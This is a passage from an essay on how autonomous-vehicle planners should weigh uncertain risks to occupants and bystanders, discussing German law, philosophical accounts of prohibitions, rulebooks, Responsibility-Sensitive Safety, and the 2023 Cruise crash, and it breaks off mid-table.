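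These results come mostly from T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 scenarios, and they concern small risks. On the cliff road, the balanced version would give the same answer as naive harm minimisation, because taking the mean halves both the 0.9 and the 1.2 without changing which is smaller. The version that counts only the risk to others would leave the road however small the chance of people ahead. A separate penalty for crossing the road boundary, which the researchers added to make the driving realistic, would keep either car on the road.

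### Tail-risk measures and chance constraints

Engineers who worry about rare disasters often replace the average loss with a tail-risk measure. The best known is conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. If the car stays on the cliff road, the worst 5% includes the 3% of cases in which forty people die and another 2% in which nobody does. The average is 40 × 0.03 / 0.05, or 24 deaths. If the car leaves the road, the occupant dies in all of the worst 5% of cases, so the average is one death.

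This makes the passenger's position much worse. The car would leave the road whenever the chance of people ahead exceeded 0.125%, or one in 800. Buchak's risk-weighted theory had the same effect because it also gives extra weight to the forty deaths. A tail-risk measure can protect the passenger if the planner calculates it for each person separately instead of for the total death toll. The passenger's figure is then 1 if the car leaves the road, and the figure for each person ahead is 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.6, if it stays. A planner that minimised the highest individual figure would stay on the road.

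A chance constraint requires the probability of an unwanted event, usually a collision, to stay below a fixed value:

P(collision) ≤ δ

With δ at 5%, staying on the cliff road is allowed and leaving is not. With δ at 1%, neither is allowed, and a planner that treats the constraint as absolute has no path left. It needs a fallback, such as the Munich planner's validity levels. A constraint on collision probability also ignores severity, so it treats a 4% chance of scraping a bollard like a 4% chance of killing a pedestrian. The Munich limit avoids this by multiplying probability by harm.

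Both methods use a single set of predictions, but people on the road may do several quite different things. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from the car's changing estimates of what other road users intend. It is a form of contingency planning, in which the car prepares for several possible futures and commits to one response as late as it can. Near the cliff, this would favor starting to brake while it was still unclear whether anyone was ahead.

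### How people trade probability against severity

The balanced planners rely on the assumption that people will accept a slightly higher risk to themselves to spare others a larger one. Krügel and Uhl tested this in December 2021 with a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it sideways in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was very small but grew as the car came closer to either vehicle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely.

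On average, people placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers. This made a collision more likely than staying in the middle would have, but it made the worse collision less likely. Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was barely detectable. An earlier survey by Krügel and Uhl, which added explicit risks to trolley-style dilemmas, also found that people consider both probability and severity.

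Imagining themselves inside the self-driving car made no significant difference to participants' choices. They accepted a higher chance of their own death to reduce the number of people who might die. To check whether people had misunderstood the task, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back, and 99 of 108 correctly said that the middle position was the safest for the car.

This contrasts with six studies by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016), in which deaths were certain. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but preferred to buy a car that would protect its own passengers. Krügel and Uhl think people are more altruistic when they have a good chance of surviving, and compare this to entering a burning building to rescue a child. The method may also explain part of the difference, because moving a picture of a car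 put participants at no risk and they may not have identified with its passenger. The sample was also German, although Krügel and Uhl published an international survey in 2025.

Together, the two sets of findings fit a planner that minimises total harm while everyone's risk is low and refuses to push any one person's risk too high. They don't show where designers should set the limit. Krügel and Uhl described the risk only as very small, and in the earlier studies death was certain, so the surveys don't cover risks between 0.03 and 0.9, the range in which a limit would protect the passenger on the cliff road.

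## Duties and prohibitions that outrank the total

A risk limit has to be a number, but lawyers and philosophers mostly prefer rules without numbers. These rules forbid certain actions outright, and the planner may minimise expected harm only among the rest. Several address emergencies much like the cliff-road case, but some protect the person the car would sacrifice and others protect the people outside the car.

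### The Ethics Commission's own cliff

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission chaired by a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, the car industry and the Catholic Church. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) sets out 20 rules and discusses a case in which a highly automated car on a cliffside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could drive off the cliff or risk killing the children. In the automated car, the programmer makes that choice in advance. The Commission was more concerned about who made the choice than about which choice was right. Even a programmer who chose correctly would be deciding on another person's death in general terms, without seeing the situation.

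Four of the rules bear on the cliff-road case:

- Rule 5 tells designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example through defensive driving, better brakes or keeping the cars to roads they can handle.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 denies that anyone can standardise a genuine choice between lives, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 bans distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and bans offsetting victims against one another. It accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also forbids those who take part in creating traffic risks to sacrifice those who don't.

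The ban on offsetting comes from a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that killing the passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission adds that nobody may impose a duty on individuals to sacrifice themselves for others, even if the others can't be saved any other way. The occupant is safe if the car stays on the cliff road, so driving over the edge would be such a sacrifice. The car stays on the road at a 3% chance that the forty people are there, and it would stay even if they were certainly there.

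The Commission qualifies the ban in two places. It would accept programming that minimises the number of victims if this reduced every road user's risk equally, because the policy would then have been in the interest of even the people it later killed. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. Leaving the cliff road fails that condition, because it only adds risk for someone who drives there daily and never walks there. The Commission also thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several lives are already in imminent danger. This exception might cover a car that is bound to hit one group or another, but the occupant on the cliff road is not yet in danger. The members could not agree on it and asked for more research.

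The last sentence of rule 9 could be used to argue against protecting the occupant, who takes part in creating the risk, while coach passengers stranded by a landslide arguably don't. Staying on the road might then count as sacrificing the passengers. The report never defines "non-involved", but it says that protecting oneself is not automatically subordinate to protecting innocent others. The sentence probably forbids steering a danger towards bystanders, but does not require anyone to drive off a cliff to save them.

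In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023), one of the two critics of the Munich planner, finds this mixture of bans and permissions confused. Kirchmair also thinks the airliner is the wrong comparison, because shooting it down is certain to kill the passengers, whereas a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm and so often offsets probabilities rather than lives. This is persuasive for most traffic, where a manoeuvre shifts a few percentage points of risk from one person to another. It is much less persuasive on the cliff road, where a 90% chance of death is close to the certain death the court had in mind.

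### What reached the statute book

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under its second paragraph, a car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
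- If danger to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

Lawmakers adopted rule 9's ban on distinguishing between people by personal traits but, as Kirchmair points out, left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another. They also did not add a duty to save the larger number of people.

The section therefore leaves the cliff-road case open. Putting life above property doesn't help when there are lives on both sides, and being one of forty is not a personal characteristic, so the car is apparently allowed to count the people on each side. The clause on human life does at least cover uncertain cases, because its German text uses the word *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment rather than harm. That wording was already in the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes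 und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think it plausible that the Act implies a ban on offsetting, given the Commission's report and the court's rulings. But they want a clear public decision so companies don't have to make their own. They also ask whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic. If it isn't, a car could be programmed to hit a jaywalker instead of someone obeying the law.

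The Act requires a car to put itself into a "minimal-risk state" when it can't continue safely. In the bill, this meant the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. The final definition, which Kriebitz and colleagues quote, adds the vehicle's occupants. The definition covers coming to a standstill but gives no guidance on swerving.

German law requires autonomous cars to compare risks, subject to a few prohibitions. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree last amended in May 2026, sets out the detailed requirements. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects. It must then weigh the risks to everything the law protects, within the limits of section 1e, and brake or take evasive action accordingly.

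An annex to the decree adds what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it may not prioritize its occupants over them. Like the similar ban in European Union approval law, the rule doesn't require the car to put its occupants second. It also lets a car choose to stay on the cliff road because the road is probably clear.

The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of these vehicles was more cautious still. In its non-binding 2020 report, it declined to give a concrete solution for every dilemma, partly because it might be difficult for a car to switch from ordinary risk management to a special mode for dilemmas. It wanted the public involved in finding answers. The group concentrated on how cars distribute risk in normal traffic, and recommended that no category of road user should end up in more danger than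 today. It also suggested that cars could compensate for the vulnerability of cyclists and pedestrians, for instance by giving them more room. On the cliff road, a car that followed this advice would apply whatever rule for distributing risk it used everywhere else, so the advice alone doesn't decide the case.

### Rights against being drawn into a danger

Hübner and White (2018) make a philosophical case for such prohibitions in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. They respond to Gogoll and Müller, who argue that self-interested people would all choose harm minimisation, because nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future accident and this rule gives everyone the best chance of survival.

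Hübner and White object that the same reasoning supports the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris in which, whenever transplants could save two or more patients, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill that person for the organs. Everyone's chance of survival improves, since people are more likely to need an organ than to be picked. Nearly everyone rejects the scheme, which suggests that a rule can improve everyone's odds and still wrong the people it kills.

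Hübner and White say the argument overlooks the difference between people who are already involved in a crash and people whom the car would draw into it. In their view, a car may not drive into a roadside café to save its own passengers, even if this would reduce the number of deaths. Among those already involved, it should still minimise harm. They offer two ways of separating the two groups and don't choose between them.

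Philippa Foot's work on the trolley problem suggests that people are uninvolved when they would be unharmed if nobody acted. Their right against interference outranks other people's right to be rescued. Judith Jarvis Thomson looked instead at people's claims. Someone in a café has a stronger claim against being killed than someone in traffic, because the café customer could expect to be safe, did not choose the risk and gains nothing from the car.

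The choice between Foot and Thomson decides the cliff-road case:

| Who counts as uninvolved | The occupant | The people ahead | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone unharmed if nobody acts (Foot) | Uninvolved | Involved | Stays, however many people are ahead |
| Anyone with a fair expectation of safety (Thomson) | Involved | Involved, since they are on a road | Minimises harm, so it leaves at 3% |

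Foot's distinction fully protects the passenger, but it is hard to apply to software. A planner chooses a path many times a second, so staying in the lane is as much an action as leaving it. On a mountain bend, a car that did nothing would drive off the edge. Foot thought the driver of a runaway tram kills people whichever track he takes, and should therefore kill as few as possible. Hübner and White reply that the programmer is more like a bystander at the switch than like the driver. This is only partly convincing, because the programmer also wrote the software that brought the car round the bend.

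They also claim that fixed constraints have a practical advantage. A car that never swerves into neighbouring lanes or certain zones is easier for other people to predict, and its behaviour depends less on estimates of consequences. This advantage holds for a constraint based on the car's current lane, but applying Thomson's distinction would require the car to know what people had consented to and what they could expect, which its sensors can't detect.

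### Who chose the journey

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen treats responsibility for the danger as decisive. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer on to the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer towards the man, even though this would put fewer people at risk, because the students recklessly created the danger. If the three were instead marathon runners whom misleading signs had sent on to an open road, they would not be responsible for the danger, and the driver should minimise harm.

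Kauppinen calls the students "liable" to harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to bear this particular risk, not that they deserve to be hurt. People are liable if they voluntarily did something that they could have known might force a risk on somebody, and had a reasonable alternative. Other things being equal, anyone who can direct the risk should direct it towards the liable person.

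The argument becomes controversial when Kauppinen applies it to passengers. In one example, a freak event sends Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is liable to a small degree because he chose to travel by car and could have known that this might endanger someone, while Janey is not liable at all. The programmer, who has no special obligation to either, should therefore put more of the risk on Jerry by default. Since Jerry's liability is small, Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the car has perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering him and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey.

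Kauppinen designed the lottery for two people facing similar risks. If a designer used it unchanged on the cliff road, the passenger would have a 72% chance of dying (0.8 × 0.9), even if only one person might be ahead. Slight responsibility can hardly justify so high a risk. A designer could instead treat the four-to-one odds as a weight, counting an outsider's death four times as much as an occupant's. The break-even probability would then fall from 2.25% to 0.56%.

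Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a passenger whose car crashes did nothing other passengers didn't do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen accepts that this rules out blame, but thinks it can still be fair for the person who chose the risky activity to bear the resulting harm. This is harder to justify for a child in the back seat, who chose nothing. Kauppinen would also excuse someone with no reasonable alternative, such as a driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital, so the car would need information about why people were travelling. Kauppinen likens users to supervisors who share responsibility for their staff, but that comparison hardly fits someone who has hailed a robotaxi.

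Kauppinen concedes that current autonomous cars can't tell a reckless pedestrian from an unlucky one. This limitation is also a problem for the responsibility term in the Munich planner. He sees it as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to have human drivers take over where cars and people mix closely.

### The case for the occupant

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, argued in an interview with Car and Driver that if a car can be sure of saving at least one person, it should save the one inside it. After an outcry, the parent company, Daimler, said that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh human lives. Kirchmair takes the episode as evidence that companies should not make these decisions, and it gave the Mercedes rule its name.

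The best-known evidence on what buyers want comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans conducted between June and November 2015.

| Study | Participants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Average approval was 23% when the sacrifice saved one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved |
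| 3 | 259 | With a family member aboard, the median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, the car that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint in every scenario |
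| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this gap between what people approve of and what they would buy a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to rely on other people's altruism. A law could remove the temptation, but they warn that it might delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

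The surveys are weaker evidence about the cliff road. Every outcome in them was certain, so participants never judged a sacrifice that would probably be pointless. They earned 25 cents each and had almost certainly never shopped for such a car. Purchase intentions also matter less for robotaxis, whose passengers can refuse to ride but don't buy the vehicle. And a reluctance to buy shows what people want, which may differ from what they are entitled to, just as drivers might prefer a car that ignored speed limits without being entitled to one.

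### Weak evidence and priority

Von Hugo pointed out that a car's software can't predict with certainty what will happen to the people it would sacrifice the car to save. This argument is better than his conclusion. It concerns the available evidence and doesn't depend on the occupant being a customer.

An occupant could make two different claims. The first is that the car should prefer its occupant's life to other people's when the risks are equal. The second is that the car should not expose anyone, inside or outside it, to near-certain death to avoid a danger that probably isn't there.

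The two rules give different answers when the case is reversed. A bus with forty passengers is approaching a bridge, and its software estimates a 3% probability that the bridge has collapsed, which would kill everyone aboard. The only escape is to mount the pavement, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian. The expected deaths are again 1.2 for carrying on and 0.9 for swerving. The bus mounts the pavement if occupants have priority, but carries on towards the bridge if people have a claim against being killed on weak evidence. That claim protects the pedestrian here as it protects the passenger on the cliff road, so it doesn't conflict with the Mercedes rule.

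The two claims also lead to different results when the evidence improves. If the forty people on the cliff road were clearly visible, the claim that the passenger has priority would still protect the passenger, but the claim against acting on weak evidence would no longer apply. The German ban on offsetting protects the passenger whether the evidence is weak or strong, so it is stronger than the intuition behind the original objection.

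The people who may be ahead can also object that, if they are there, the car will kill them because it acted on odds of 97 to 3. But none of them faces nearly as high a risk as the passenger, so only the sum of their forty smaller complaints could justify sacrificing the passenger. Anyone who accepts the passenger's claim has to reject adding complaints together in this way, at least when one person's risk is very high and the others' are low. The claim weakens as the probability that people are ahead rises. At 50%, each of them has more than half as much at stake as the passenger, and it is hard to explain why forty of them should not count for more than one.

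None of the laws described here explicitly recognises such a claim. A designer could build it in as a rule, applying to everybody, that prohibits an action when the probability that it will kill someone exceeds a threshold set close to certainty.

### Duties as constraints, goals as costs

Engineers have a natural place for prohibitions. At Stanford University, Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and colleagues used model predictive control, in which software repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving, carries out the beginning and plans again. At each step it solves a problem of the form

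minimise J(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

where x is a planned path, J adds up its costs, and g measures how far the path breaks a constraint. The Stanford researchers treated duties as constraints and goals as costs. A path that hits an obstacle breaks a constraint, so no saving of time can make up for it, whereas jerky steering merely raises the cost.

Designers could treat a traffic law as either a constraint or a cost. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the lane on a road with a double line down the middle. If the line is a constraint, the car waits behind the vehicle indefinitely. If crossing it is a cost, the car goes round once the other lane is clear, as most human drivers would.

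To leave the planner an option when every path breaks a constraint, engineers commonly add a slack variable s, which lets the path break the constraint by that amount at a price λ for each unit:

minimise J(x) + λs subject to g(x) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

Allowing slack turns the constraint into a penalty. On the cliff road, a penalty for leaving equal to 20 deaths would raise the break-even probability to (0.9 + 20) / 40, or about 52%. A penalty above 39.1 deaths would keep the car on the road however likely it was that 40 people were ahead. With 400 people, a penalty of 39.1 would keep the car on the road only if the probability was below 10%. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition has to rule out slack or make the penalty larger than any harm the planner can calculate.

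Gerdes and Thornton also sketched a ranking modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A car should give first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then other objects. The ranking omits the occupant's life, so applying it literally on the cliff road would send the car over the edge to avoid pedestrians, killing the passenger just as minimizing total expected harm can.

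### Rulebooks

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that later became part of Motional, developed a more general system called a rulebook and used it in the company's cars. A path scores zero on a rule it obeys, and higher the more seriously it breaks the rule. The designer ranks the rules. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

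The ranking can be partial, so a regulator could fix the most important priorities and let manufacturers fill in the rest without reversing them. The ranking also makes moral choices visible. Suppose a rulebook for the cliff road has one rule against killing people outside the car and another against killing its occupant, and scores each by expected deaths. Staying scores 1.2 on the first rule and zero on the second, while leaving scores zero and 0.9.

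| Ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| People outside above the occupant | Leaves |
| The occupant above people outside | Stays |
| Both in one rule that adds the deaths | Leaves, since 0.9 is less than 1.2 |
| Neither ranked above the other | Neither path is better |
| A rule against leaving the road, above both | Stays |

In the fourth row, a lower-ranked rule against leaving the road can't override a difference on a higher rule, so the designer would have to add a priority or some other way of choosing. The first row would apply even to a very small chance of someone being ahead, which is a general difficulty with ranked priority. The second row would probably violate the Mercedes rule in Germany. Designers using a rulebook therefore still have to decide what to forbid, but the rulebook makes it difficult to hide that decision inside a set of weights.

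### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The most widely known set of fixed driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and responds properly when others create a danger, not to minimise total harm.

RSS translates everyday duties into formulas. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

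d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within set limits. The rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The safe distance is

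10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

If the gap becomes shorter, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 13 metres would be enough. The decree of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires manufacturers to assume that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that figure for the front car and the original figure for the rear car, the distance would be 34 metres.

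RSS also requires caution where the view is limited, which protects the passenger on the cliff road more than any rule about the final choice. Under the same assumptions, a car with only 40 metres of clear road visible round a bend should travel at no more than about 60 km/h so that it can stop for someone standing there. At 72 km/h it would need 54 metres. At the lower speed, the car would not face the choice unless people appeared within its stopping distance or the sensors missed them.

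The RSS rule on evasive action requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. Driving off the cliff would cause another one, so RSS gives the car no duty to do it, whether the chance of people ahead is 3% or 100%. If the car could avoid the crash by moving into an empty lane, it would have to do so. The rule is too weak for cases between these two because it ignores severity. A car that could save forty people by scraping a parked van would have no duty to do so, since the scrape is also a crash. RSS needs a further rule, or a comparison of harms, to deal with such cases.

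Mobileye builds RSS into its driving systems, and other companies can use the published formulas. RSS also influenced IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that lists the assumptions safety models should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake and how long they take to respond. The standard doesn't require RSS or prescribe values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers can both comply while their cars keep very different distances from other road users.

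## How fixed rules behave when the facts are uncertain

Designers use fixed rules so that a car doesn't have to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely death. But a rule such as "never kill anyone" concerns outcomes, and a car can only estimate how likely an outcome is, so someone still has to decide how the rule treats a small chance of breaking it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three options. The rule could forbid any action that might break it, only actions that are certain to break it, or actions whose chance of breaking it exceeds a threshold. The second option is useless in a car because software can never establish with certainty that a path will kill someone, so the rule would never apply. The other two options each recreate a version of the problem that the rule was meant to solve.

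### A car that may never risk a life

Suppose a rule always ranks life above property, as German law and many rulebooks do, and also counts every risk to life, however small. A one-in-a-trillion risk to life then outweighs any amount of property damage. If braking slightly harder would save a row of parked cars but add a one-in-a-trillion risk to the passenger, the car has to wreck the parked cars.

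Under such a ranking, property damage matters only when two paths pose exactly the same risk to life, and calculated risks are almost never equal. If one path has a risk of 1.000 in a billion and another has 1.001 in a billion, the planner takes the first, even if that path destroys the car. The difference is one in a trillion, far smaller than the error in either estimate, so estimation error determines which path the planner takes.

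An outright ban on risking life is worse, because every option breaks it and so it gives no guidance. A car that just meets the European Union's indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours still carries a risk of about one in 36 billion for each second of driving, so the ban would forbid it to drive even for a second. Stopping would break the ban too, because someone might run into the back of the car. Huemer finds the same difficulty in an absolute duty to keep promises, since almost anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten.

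Robots that move among people face this difficulty in practice. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious predictions about each person together block all the available space.

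Suppose, for example, that five people walk towards a delivery robot, spaced two metres apart across a wide pavement. The robot is half a metre wide, and its software assumes that each person might drift sideways at up to half a metre per second. Even ignoring the width of their bodies, the gap that is certain to stay free between two neighbours shrinks to one metre after one second. After a second and a half it is half a metre, and beyond that the robot no longer fits. A planner that looks three seconds ahead and accepts only paths that are certain to be clear finds none between them.

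Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with the quality of the individual predictions or their uncertainty. If the five people were walking shoulder to shoulder, a robot that knew exactly where each of them was heading would still find no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there leaves this out. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) points out that a workable path typically exists even when the planner has found none.

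Some later planners are therefore designed to predict cooperation. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) uses interacting Gaussian processes to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the forecast includes people stepping aside. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts where pedestrians will create a zone in which the robot could freeze or get in the way, and steers the robot round it early. In difficult indoor scenarios, it reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods and raised success rates by up to 50%.

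Planners that count on people to step aside for a robot accept a small risk of harm, because the robot will sometimes meet someone who is looking at a phone. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety accepts a similar risk when it assumes that the car in front can't brake harder than a fixed limit. Once designers accept some risk, they need to set a threshold for how much.

### Small permitted risks add up

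Jackson and Smith (2006) raised the best-known objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, which argues against absolutism, the view that some kinds of action are wrong whatever the consequences. In their example, recounted in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but permissible to kill a deliberate attacker to save others. An absolutist who won't shoot if there is any chance the skier is innocent must let the ten die, even if the skier is almost certainly acting on purpose.

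A threshold seems more sensible. Say that shooting is permissible if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%. Now put two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits either shot. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.92² ≈ 15.4%

so the rule forbids shooting both. A marksman who fires twice has done two permissible things and one forbidden thing, although the forbidden thing consists of nothing but the two permissible ones.

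Huemer thinks many absolutists would allow the shooting even if the skier meant no harm, and he prefers the example of criminal trials. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, what standard of proof should a court use? If it required absolute certainty, it could never punish anyone. If it used any lower standard and tried enough defendants, it would be practically certain to punish some innocent people, and whoever sets up the courts knows this.

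He also extends the argument beyond absolute duties to every theory with ranked priorities, including theories about which goods matter most. There the paradox can reverse, so that two actions are each wrong alone but right together. Suppose a carmaker must fit any safety feature with more than a one-in-a-million chance per car of saving a life, whatever its cost. If two sensors each have a 0.6-in-a-million chance, and the chances add up, the company may leave out either one when engineers propose them separately but must fit both when engineers propose them as a package.

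The paradox has deadly consequences in a fleet because small risks add up over many manoeuvres. A single lane change that meets a limit of one death in 10 million per manoeuvre is very safe, but a billion manoeuvres at that limit would cause 100 deaths on average. The fleet of 10,000 cars from the earlier example would reach a billion in under a year if each car made 30 manoeuvres an hour.

The same number can therefore be strict or lax, depending on what it applies to. The table uses that fleet's 36.5 million hours of driving a year and assumes that every car always operates at the limit.

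| The limit of one in 10 million applies to | Times an hour | Deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour of driving | 1 | 3.65 |
| Each manoeuvre | 30 | 110 |
| Each two-second plan | 1,800 | 6,570 |

Most plans carry far less risk than the limit permits, so these figures are upper bounds. They still matter for planners like the Munich one, which checks each short path against its risk limit. Such a limit can stop a single reckless manoeuvre, but designers can infer very little from it about how many people the fleet will hurt in a year.

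### What the replies cost

An absolutist can reply that the threshold should apply to whole plans instead of single acts. The marksman could then shoot either skier but not both, because the second shot would take the total risk over 10%. Huemer finds this plausible for two acts but not for thousands. Even if the fleet in the table met the limit of one death in 10 million hours, it would have about a 97% chance of killing at least one person in its first year. A threshold lower than that for whole plans would ban the fleet, however many lives it saved compared with human drivers.

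The rule must also specify whose acts belong to the plan. If only an agent's own acts count, a jury that has already convicted one doubtful defendant needs stronger evidence against the next. Similarly, a car that took more risks in the morning would have to drive more cautiously in the afternoon, and two cars with identical sensor data at the same junction would have to behave differently if one had taken more risks earlier. If everyone's acts count, one company's cars would have to slow down because a rival's had driven badly. Regulators avoid some of these problems by limiting the average number of deaths per hour instead of the probability of a death. This is workable, but it sets an acceptable number of deaths and so gives up the idea that killing is forbidden whatever the benefits.

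Another reply is to limit the risk to each person. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, since neither has more than an 8% chance of being an innocent victim. This fits the passenger's complaint on the cliff road, which was about one person's near-certain death, not a total. Huemer objects with a wartime case in which the limit is 10%. A soldier can end the war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can instead let a computer choose one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

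The soldier's case is far-fetched, but a planner with a limit on individual risk has the same gap whenever it compares a risk to one person with slightly lower risks to many. Small risks to the same person also add up. A pedestrian who crosses in front of 20 robotaxis a day, each imposing the maximum allowed risk of one in 10 million, faces a risk of about one in 1,400 over a year. To cap that total, the cars would have to recognise the pedestrian and share a running record of the risk, which would be a serious invasion of privacy.

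Huemer's own solution replaces infinite priority with graded weights. If the certainty of breaking a rule counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of breaking it counts with weight p × W. The weight of two risks together is then the sum of their separate weights, so the paradox disappears. Tiny risks also lose their absurd priority. If a life counts as much as $10 million of property, a one-in-a-trillion risk to life is worth avoiding only if avoiding it costs less than a thousandth of a cent.

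The drawback of graded weights is that enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. On the cliff road, counting a needless sacrifice ten times over stopped protecting the passenger once the crowd grew to 400. Graded weights are still expected-harm reasoning, with some kinds of harm weighted more heavily, so they have the same difficulty with large numbers.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that ranked priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. A common way to make them workable is to treat risks below some very low level as zero, but this brings back the difficulties of ignoring small probabilities.

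A more promising option is to forbid something the agent can be sure about. Huemer discusses this in connection with the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but may know that he doesn't intend it to. Huemer thinks uncertainty remains, because the pilot can still be unsure whether the people he means to hit are innocent. A car, however, can follow a rule about its own path, such as "Never plan a path across the road's edge." The planner can check this rule exactly against its map, without estimating the probability that anybody is ahead. But such a rule no longer tracks what people care about. It also depends on the map being right, and the map was wrong in the best-documented failure of a fallback rule.

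### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. It filed both reports with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

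The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there without braking and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. The table combines Exponent's timings with those in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on the same two reports.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | What the software had inferred |
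|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | Neither she nor the Nissan will enter the car's path |
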